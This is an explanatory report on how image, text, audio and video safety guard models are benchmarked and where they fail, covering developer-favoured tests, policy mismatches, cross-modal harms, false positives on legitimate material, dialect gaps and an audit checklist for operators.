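A guard usually does best on the test that its own developers made. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* gives a clear example:

| Model | LlavaGuard's test | UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 57.1 | 41.7 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 84.6 | 43.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 71.8 | 62.4 |

QwenGuard, from the LlavaGuard team, beat the untuned model by 27 points on LlavaGuard's test but by only two points on UnsafeBench. SafeGuard-VL, trained on the same data with a different method, did worse than QwenGuard on LlavaGuard's test but much better on UnsafeBench. Other developers' results fit this pattern. *Shieldstral* reports that LlavaGuard-7B had the highest score on LlavaGuard's test, at 81.4%, while Ant Group measured 0.58 for LlavaGuard on UnsafeBench.

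A guard can gain this advantage without training on the test items themselves, because training on another part of the same data set teaches it how the annotators separate safe from unsafe content. MMDS, a test of conversations about images, comes from LLaVAShield's developers, and Ant Group used the training portion of MMDS for SingGuard. On MMDS requests, LLaVAShield and SingGuard-8B both scored 0.99, while the best of the other models scored 0.80.

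SingGuard's average for images with text includes two columns from MMDS and one from BeaverTails-V, both data sets that Ant Group used for training. Without these three columns, SingGuard-8B's lead over GPT-5.1 falls from 7.4 points to 4.5. That is still a substantial lead, although training data from some of the other test families may also have helped.

A very small lead can depend almost entirely on one test. On text prompts, SingGuard-8B beat YuFeng-XGuard by 0.7 points averaged over nine tests, one of which was Ant Group's internal test. Without that test, the lead is 0.1 points.

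The choice of competitors matters too. Nemotron 3.5, SingGuard and Shieldstral each have the best average for images in their developers' own comparisons, and all three claims can be true:

| Guard | Image tests its developers used | Best average among | Missing competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 | VLGuard, MM-SafetyBench | Llama Guards, OmniGuard, Gemma | SingGuard, Shieldstral |
| SingGuard | Eight sets with text, six without | Twelve or so guards and general models | Nemotron 3.5, Shieldstral |
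| Shieldstral | VLGuard, UnsafeBench, LlavaGuard's test | Nemotron 3.5, Llama Guard 4, OmniGuard and others | SingGuard, GuardReasoner-VL |

*Shieldstral* reports an average F1 of 83.8% on its three image tests, compared with 77.6% for the runner-up, OmniGuard, which also handles audio and video. Shieldstral's average can't be ranked against SingGuard's average of 0.91 because the two cover different tests.

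Even results on the same test may not be comparable. NVIDIA reports an F1 of 0.22 on VLGuard for a guard it calls "Omni", presumably OmniGuard, while Wang and colleagues measured 0.58 for OmniGuard-7B. Mistral reports that the guard averaged 77.6% over three tests including VLGuard, which it could not have reached with 0.22 on VLGuard, even with perfect scores on the other two. The groups may have used different versions or prompts, or read the output differently. A buyer choosing between two guards should run both on the same items.

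### When a correct verdict counts as an error

Suppose a test has 100 pictures, and annotators labelled 50 of them unsafe, including 20 for spam. A guard has no rule against spam but otherwise agrees with the annotators. It flags the other 30 unsafe pictures, so its precision is 100%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 0.75. A reader of the results would conclude that the guard misses four violations in ten, although it made no mistakes under its own policy.

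QwenGuard was tested on UnsafeBench under a different policy from the one it had learned. UnsafeBench has no written policy, so the SafeGuard-VL evaluation put OpenAI's content policy in the prompt. QwenGuard had learned LlavaGuard's nine categories, which don't include politics, spam or deception, and it averaged 13 on those three. It averaged 48 on the other six test categories, which are closer to what it learned. The mismatch explains part of its low overall score, but 48 is far below the 84.6 it scored on its own model family's test. Some of the remaining gap may come from different exceptions within the same category, such as those for art or education, and some probably comes from a real lack of skill.

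An adaptive guard can still be scored against labels that don't match its policy, because the tester has to write that policy. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tested guards on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts labeled for toxicity and jailbreaking. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard did not mention jailbreaks and counted anything outside its list as safe, while the instructions for IBM's Granite Guardian listed jailbreak attempts. If a prompt was unsafe only because it was a jailbreak, gpt-oss-safeguard could follow its policy exactly and be marked wrong, while Granite Guardian would be marked right.

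Testers can reduce these errors by giving every adaptive guard the same rules, taken from the annotators' instructions. For a fixed guard, they should separately report the categories it doesn't cover. Relabelling a sample of its apparent mistakes under its own policy would show how many are real.

### Comparisons by outsiders

Few comparisons of guards are independent of the guards' developers. In one that is, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran several guards on 7,232 English text prompts. It used each guard's documented format where one existed, which is fairer than using a single prompt for every model. Ant Group used a shared interface in its comparison, which may explain why the guard WildGuard scored only 0.52 on replies from a test made by WildGuard's own developers.

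Artificial Analysis concluded that no single guard is best, because some catch more unsafe prompts and others block fewer safe ones. It says its analysis was independent, but it partnered with NVIDIA, whose guards were among those tested. The comparison also didn't include images.

Wang and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, do include them. They collected 183,977 items from 37 sources and compared seven general models with eight guards. They aren't complete outsiders, since they trained three of the guards themselves and Alibaba makes the Qwen models, but other groups built most of the models. The table shows some of their results for images with text:

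| Model | Kind | VLGuard, F1 | MM-SafetyBench, recall | SIUO, recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | General | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | General | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 45% |
| OmniGuard-7B | Guard | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 3% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | Guard | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 74% |
| MultiGuard | Guard | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 84% |

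SIUO contains risks that arise from combining an image with text. The false-alarm column shows how often each filter flagged ordinary pictures paired with harmless wording that resembles a jailbreak, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown. MultiGuard caught everything in MM-SafetyBench but also flagged 84% of these harmless items.

OmniGuard-7B and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B were both built from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and both did worse than that base model on VLGuard. Their training led to opposite errors. OmniGuard rarely raises a false alarm but misses most cross-modal risks, while GuardReasoner-Omni catches many more of those risks but also flags three-quarters of the harmless items.

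Two general models ranked first and second overall, MiMo-V2.5 with 91.9 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 87.6. OmniGuard-7B was third with 86.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of three scores: one for catching unsafe items, one for passing ordinary ones, and one for resisting misleading wording and blank inputs. OmniGuard placed third because of its low rate of false alarms, but an operator worried mainly about missed violations would rank it much lower.

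### The cost of a general model as judge

GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash all have successors, so these comparisons probably understate how well current frontier models judge images. For many operators, though, price and speed are bigger obstacles to using these models than accuracy.

A new type of product, the decision model, has made automated judging cheaper. Like Shieldstral, it returns a choice or a yes-or-no answer with a probability and writes no text. *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026) describes the first well-known example, Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. The company says Jev usually answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds and costs $0.042 per million input tokens.

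Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) compares Jev with general models on 534 decisions. The site wrote its own test, which covers general decisions rather than image safety, so the results are only a rough guide. The first two numeric columns are scores out of 100.

| Model | Intelligence | Calibration | Cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 90 | 83 | $40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 97 | 90 | $242 |
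| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 68 | $264 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | $594 |

Nemotron 3.5 takes 33 milliseconds to check a text against a custom policy, so a million checks, run one after another, would occupy an H100 chip for about nine hours. If renting the chip cost $3 an hour, that would come to $28. A million images with text, at 76 milliseconds each, would take 21 hours and cost $63. Running several checks at once would reduce these times and costs, but an operator with little traffic would pay for a chip that sits idle much of the time.

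General models are therefore cheap enough for many text products, and Jev costs about as much as running a small guard. Images need more input tokens, so judging them would cost more than the table shows. Thresholds need tuning here too, and Saha (2026) warns in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* against keeping the default of 0.50 without checking it.

An operator could also combine the two and use a general model only for the uncertain cases. In the earlier example of a million uploads, 31,700 images scored between 0.50 and 0.99. At GPT-5.6 Luna's price for text, checking them all with the model would cost about $8. Even if images cost ten times as much, the model would be far cheaper than 264 hours of human review, though people would still have to check a sample of its decisions. The general model would not catch any of the 1,000 unsafe images that scored below 0.50.

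## Finding where a guard fails

An operator who has chosen a guard model from published comparisons still doesn't know which inputs it will get wrong. Two guards with the same F1 score can fail on quite different inputs and need different fixes. A guard that misses threats split between an image and its caption needs different training data, while one that wrongly flags tax forms may only need a better rule.

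### Harm in the combination

*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the words "I want to fly" with a photograph of a person standing on a rooftop. Neither is alarming alone, but together they suggest suicide. Guards often miss such cross-modal risks, and many tests don't reveal this weakness because the picture or the text alone is enough to show the harm.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldVLM*, collected 2,100 pairs in which neither part looks harmful. Half are statements, like posts on social media, and half are requests to an assistant. About 30% came from existing tests. For the rest, GPT-4o invented harmful situations and divided each one between a text and a description of a picture, which an image generator then drew. GPT-4o and human annotators checked that each part was harmless alone. The researchers distinguish five ways in which the parts combine:

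| How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|
| The picture changes what a word refers to | "Odd clothing" with a picture of ethnic costume |
| The setting makes an ordinary act offensive | Telling jokes, with a picture of people in mourning |
| A symbol stands for something else | Clowns used to express contempt |
| The viewer infers an intention | "Follow someone" with a shadowy figure |
| The viewer needs cultural knowledge | Bringing chrysanthemums, a mourning flower in some cultures, to a wedding |

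Most models did best when the setting caused the harm and had more trouble with symbols and cultural knowledge.

On a test with almost equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, OpenAI's moderation model was right on 50% of both statements and requests, because it let nearly everything through. Llama Guard 3 Vision was right on 52% of requests. GPT-4o reached 75% on statements and 88% on requests. ShieldVLM, a guard the researchers trained on other pairs from the same collection, reached 89% and 91%.

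ShieldVLM's scores may be too high. Nearly all the harmful statements have generated pictures, while the harmless ones in its training data have ordinary photographs, so a model could learn to tell generated pictures from photographs instead of recognizing harm. When Cui and colleagues trained a version that gave verdicts without reasoning, its average accuracy on this kind of harm barely changed (84.2% instead of 85.0%), but its accuracy on openly harmful content from other sources fell from 89.2% to 83.7%. They suspect this version had learned superficial patterns.

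*SingGuard* introduces a test, SingGuard-Bench, whose attack section includes requests split between a harmless picture and a harmless text. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Harmful items caught, all image-text cases | Harmful items caught, attack section | Safe items flagged, attack section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 97% | 27% | 1% |
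| GuardReasoner-VL | 92% | 37% | 5% |
| SafeGuard-VL | 81% | 43% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67% | 68% | 4% |
| LLaVAShield | 100% | 98% | 38% |
| SingGuard-4B | 97% | 67% | 7% |
| SingGuard-8B | 100% | 92% | 6% |

Qwen3-VL-8B looks excellent in the first column but misses nearly three-quarters of the harmful items in the attack section. LLaVAShield catches almost all of them, but only by flagging more than a third of the safe items. SingGuard-8B does well on both counts, though Ant Group also trained it on requests split in this way. Ant Group doesn't explain why the 4B version of SingGuard did much worse than the 2B version, which caught 92% of the harmful items.

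Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in 15 general models and guards. The models caught an average of 39% of the items on SIUO, in which a safe picture and a safe text combine into something harmful, compared with 63% on another test, in which the picture alone was unsafe.

Every model compared in *SingGuard* scored lower on UnsafeBench than on hateful memes, although the paper calls the memes the hardest of its image tests. Some of the apparent errors on memes may be mistakes in the labels, since annotators in the original competition did not always agree with them.

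Training on split examples clearly helps. Each one should come with two harmless counterparts, such as the rooftop photograph paired with "what a view" and a picture of an airport paired with "I want to fly". Without them, the guard may learn to flag rooftops whatever the text says. Asking a general model to reason about the combination before answering helps a little, raising GPT-4o's average accuracy from 70.2% to 73.1% in the ShieldVLM tests. Checking the assistant's reply as well is sensible but doesn't solve the problem, since GPT-4o was right on only 57% of conversations that included a reply.

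### Safe content blocked

Singh and colleagues tested Nemotron 3.5 on three collections of harmless documents and diagrams, and their results include these false-positive rates:

| Material | Nemotron 3.5 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (forms, scanned pages and other documents) | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| MMMU (questions with pictures from many academic subjects) | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| AI2D (educational diagrams) | 0.1% | 0.1% |

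The two guards have similar averages, 3.0% and 2.6%, but an insurer whose customers upload 10,000 forms a day could expect about 600 false alarms from Nemotron and 150 from Llama Guard. Singh and colleagues think Nemotron mistakes documents for privacy-sensitive material. They had already put harmless documents in the training data to prevent this, so they recommend collecting more examples aimed at the problem. They also counted every document as safe, so if the guard flagged a form that exposed someone's private details, that would count as a false alarm.

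An operator can check why forms are flagged by prompting the guard to output the violated category. If most are flagged for privacy, a rule that allows documents people submit about themselves may fix much of the problem. With Nemotron, the new policy must also repeat the default rules.

Medical, artistic and educational pictures cause more trouble than forms. SingGuard-Bench has 29,966 images of sensitive but legitimate material, including these subjects and security research. The published scores imply the following rates:

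| Model | Harmful images caught | Sensitive but safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 50% | 3% |
| SafeGuard-VL | 64% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 53% | 8% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 72% | 12% |
| SingGuard-2B | 92% | 12% |
| SingGuard-8B | 96% | 15% |
| LLaVAShield | 99% | 68% |

SingGuard-8B catches nearly twice as many harmful images as Llama Guard 4 and also flags nearly twice as many safe ones. (The published image figures for SingGuard-4B are identical to its scores on a multilingual text test, presumably because of a copying error.) The image results don't separate safe images by subject, so a hospital or an art school would have to test the model on its own pictures. Older detectors make cruder mistakes. *ASCG* (2026) notes that NudeNet can label swimwear and athletic clothing unsafe.

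Guards struggle even more with harmless pairs in which the picture or the text alone might seem unsafe, such as a scene from fiction. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested six guards on 428 such pairs. Nemotron 3.5 wrongly flagged 78% of them, and the best guard flagged 43%. Nemotron's false-positive rate therefore ranges from 0.1% to 78%, depending on the kind of safe material tested.

The way testers select safe items can also hide false positives. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed pictures the guard under test had flagged, then reported a false-positive rate of 0.0–0.4% on the rest. The same paper found that one guard blocked 76–81% of deliberately difficult harmless text.

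For art, adding a sentence to the policy may fix the failure. Xu and colleagues instruct SafeVision in one case to treat nude art as adult content and in another to treat it as normal. For medicine and education, an operator may also need training examples that resemble violations but fall under an exception.

### Harms missing from the list

A guard with a fixed list of categories may let a new kind of harm through, or flag it under the wrong category. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to train a guard to detect when a harm fits none of its categories and suggest a name for the missing one.

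They started with about 87,000 items, split almost equally among text, images and combinations of the two. During reinforcement learning, they randomly deleted categories from the list in the prompt. If the right category was missing, they rewarded the model for reporting that the harm was not on the list, and gave it a further reward if the name it suggested for the category was close in meaning to one of several synonyms for the deleted one. For example, the synonyms for one type of copyright violation include "pirated material distribution".

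To test the guard, the researchers deleted half the categories and gave it only harmful items. The table shows the range of scores across seven test sets:

| Model | F1 for noticing that a category is missing | Score for naming it, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ProGuard-7B | 57–68 | 6–33 |
| ProGuard-3B | 39–55 | 5–33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32–57 | 0–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15–43 | 4–36 |

ProGuard-7B was better than the general models at detecting when an item's category was missing from the list, because the general models tended to assign each item to one of the remaining categories. But if half the items came from deleted categories, a program that always answered "not on the list" would score 67. ProGuard-7B's best score was 68, so it may have learned little more than to give that answer more often.

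The naming score measures similarity in meaning, so a score of 20 doesn't mean that 20% of the names were right. When people picked the better of two suggested names, their choice matched the score's ranking more than 80% of the time. Even so, the results are low, and Gemini, which had no training for the task, did better than ProGuard-7B on two of the seven sets.

Deleting a category is also an easier test than a new harm would be. During training, ProGuard saw examples from every category in its own taxonomy, with different categories deleted each time. A type of fraud that appears next year will be less familiar, and the guard may not recognise it as harmful at all. These tests don't measure that failure, because every item in them was harmful.

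ProGuard's suggestions could still help a human reviewer sort unusual items. An operator can also look for new categories in user complaints and flags that fit no rule, much as NVIDIA did with its annotators' "Other" notes. People should decide whether a suggested category becomes a rule.

### Dialects, languages and groups

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters for image generators on 4,616 prompts, each written in standard American English and five other varieties of English. One prompt was for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed. NSFW-T, an open-source text filter with a threshold of 0.5, scored it 0.07 in standard American English and 0.69 in African American English.

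NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of all the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. It flagged only 8.0% in Jamaican English, so unfamiliar grammar does not always make a filter stricter. OpenAI's moderation model missed most of the harmful prompts, catching 30.0% in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Missing 70% of harmful prompts in standard English is a bigger problem than the gap between dialects.

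The researchers also added random typos to the standard prompts until a numerical similarity measure showed that the text had changed about as much as the dialect versions. The typos did not cause the same pattern of mistakes, so the filters were reacting to dialect and not just to unusual spelling. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect versions and may have used more dialect features than real speakers would.

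A shortage of examples is a likely cause. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American Language makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training data sets. Retraining NSFW-T on balanced data removed the gap. Most of the benefit came from showing the model each variety equally often during training, which a developer can do without collecting more examples.

Gaps between languages can be larger. Singh and colleagues found that the guard Granite Guardian 3.3 scored an F1 of 0.71 in English on the LinguaSafe test, but 0.59 in Vietnamese and 0.53 in Thai. Nemotron 3.5 scored between 0.71 and 0.72 in all three languages. In the Singaporean tests, OpenAI's moderation model did far worse in Tamil than in Singlish.

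A guard can have high precision and still miss most harmful items. On a multilingual set of toxic prompts in *SingGuard*, Llama Guard 3 had 95% precision but caught only 29% of the harmful items.

Some guard failures depend on whom the content mentions. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) audited four commercial text moderation services, partly by changing the identity group in a sentence and checking whether the score changed. The services had mostly corrected their bias concerning women, but not their biases concerning LGBTQ+ people and people of colour.

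There are fewer measurements for images. Singh and colleagues, for example, don't publish separate error rates for the different groups of people shown. The racial gap in OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images shows how large differences between groups can be.

A measured gap between groups can also be due to chance when the samples are small. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, audited a rebuilt version of a published classifier for TikTok videos. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe clips (16.7%) whose language the software could not identify, and 4 of 46 safe clips (8.7%) in English. If the classifier treated both groups alike, the smaller group would still get at least two of the six false alarms about 36% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a real gap of that size, an auditor would need roughly 270 safe clips from each group.

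The researchers found firmer evidence earlier in the process. The classifier receives only the first 64 tokens, or pieces of text, from a clip. Its tokenizer splits Vietnamese words into more tokens than English ones, so the classifier receives less of what a Vietnamese speaker says. This difference was statistically significant because the researchers could measure it on every clip, not just the safe ones. The fix is also simpler than retraining on new data about harm. The developer can raise the token limit or use a tokenizer that handles Vietnamese better, then retrain the classifier with that change.

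### Audio, video and several pages

Adding audio and video to a guard gives it more ways to fail on ordinary content. Wang and colleagues tested guards on harmless material from general-purpose tests. These are the shares that two guards wrongly flagged:

| Harmless input | GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | OmniGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 1% | 2% |
| Pictures with questions | 21% | 3% |
| Spoken questions | 37% | 2% |
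| Videos with questions | 47% | 5% |

GuardReasoner-Omni raises almost no false alarms on text but flags nearly half of ordinary videos, so an operator who tested it only on text would not see the problem. OmniGuard avoids it but misses many harmful items.

The researchers also replaced harmful inputs with blank pictures, silent recordings, empty videos and meaningless text. Since nothing harmful remained, a guard should have passed them all. MultiGuard flagged 79% of the blank pictures and 84% of the silent recordings. GuardReasoner-Omni and OmniGuard passed nearly everything, but a good result on blank inputs doesn't rule out false alarms on real ones.

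Safety training can make a model flag silent recordings as harmful. MiniCPM-o 4.5, a general model, flagged none of the silent recordings before it was fine-tuned as a guard and 96% afterward. Fine-tuning also made it much better at catching harmful content, so a developer who measured only recall would have considered the training a success. Adding harmless and blank recordings to the training data might prevent the problem, but the developer would have to test that.

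The models also miss harm most often in videos. In tests of single inputs, they caught on average 86% of harmful texts, 89% of harmful images and 90% of harmful audio recordings, but only 42% of harmful videos. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B had an F1 of 0.97 on the SafeWatch videos but caught only 8% of the harmful videos in this second test. A high score on one collection of videos is weak evidence of how well a guard will do on another.

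Some guards avoid these problems by limiting their input. Nemotron 3.5 takes one image per request, so an operator has to submit a ten-page document one page at a time. The guard then cannot detect harm that depends on two pages together, and every page is another chance for a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 6% per page, 46% of harmless ten-page documents would have at least one flagged page if the errors were independent. The real figure would probably be lower, because pages of the same document tend to resemble each other. Combining the pages into one image isn't a good solution, because the print might become illegible.

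### An audit for operators

People who deliberately try to evade a guard will succeed more often than tests on ordinary content suggest, so security specialists should test for evasion separately. An operator can check for the other failures with a few hundred items of each kind and some help from local reviewers:

1. **Record the set-up.** Write down the model version, prompt template, policy, threshold, and limits on text and image size. For each language, measure how much of the input actually reaches the guard.
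2. **Send blank inputs.** Try 100 of each type that the product accepts. If the guard flags several, fix that before running the other tests.
3. **Test safe content.** Have people label a random sample of ordinary uploads without seeing the guard's verdicts. Add separate sets of documents, medical images, art and educational material, and report a false-positive rate for each.
4. **Test combinations.** Write about 100 cases in which a picture and a text are harmful only together. Pair each picture with a harmless text and each text with a harmless picture. Count a case as passed only if all three verdicts are right.
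5. **Compare groups.** Ask native speakers to rewrite the same items in the languages and dialects that users speak, and change the group mentioned in otherwise identical sentences. Report missed harm and false alarms separately, with the number of items behind each rate.
6. **Look beyond the list.** Include recent harms from complaints and news reports, and see which ones the guard passes. If the guard accepts a written policy, also change a rule and check that the right verdicts change.

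The operator should decide before the audit which results would delay the launch, because a bad number is easy to excuse afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that four of the best models were only 55% accurate on sensitive topics such as ethics and politics, compared with about 90% on illegal activity and fraud. A product that depends on accuracy in the weaker categories may need human review from the first day.

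After launch, the operator should repeat the audit whenever the model, policy, threshold or type of input changes, and check a fresh sample of traffic every month. Rerunning the old items shows whether an update broke something that used to work. New items should come from appeals, complaints and content that the guard passed, and at least some of them should stay out of the training data so the next audit can use them.
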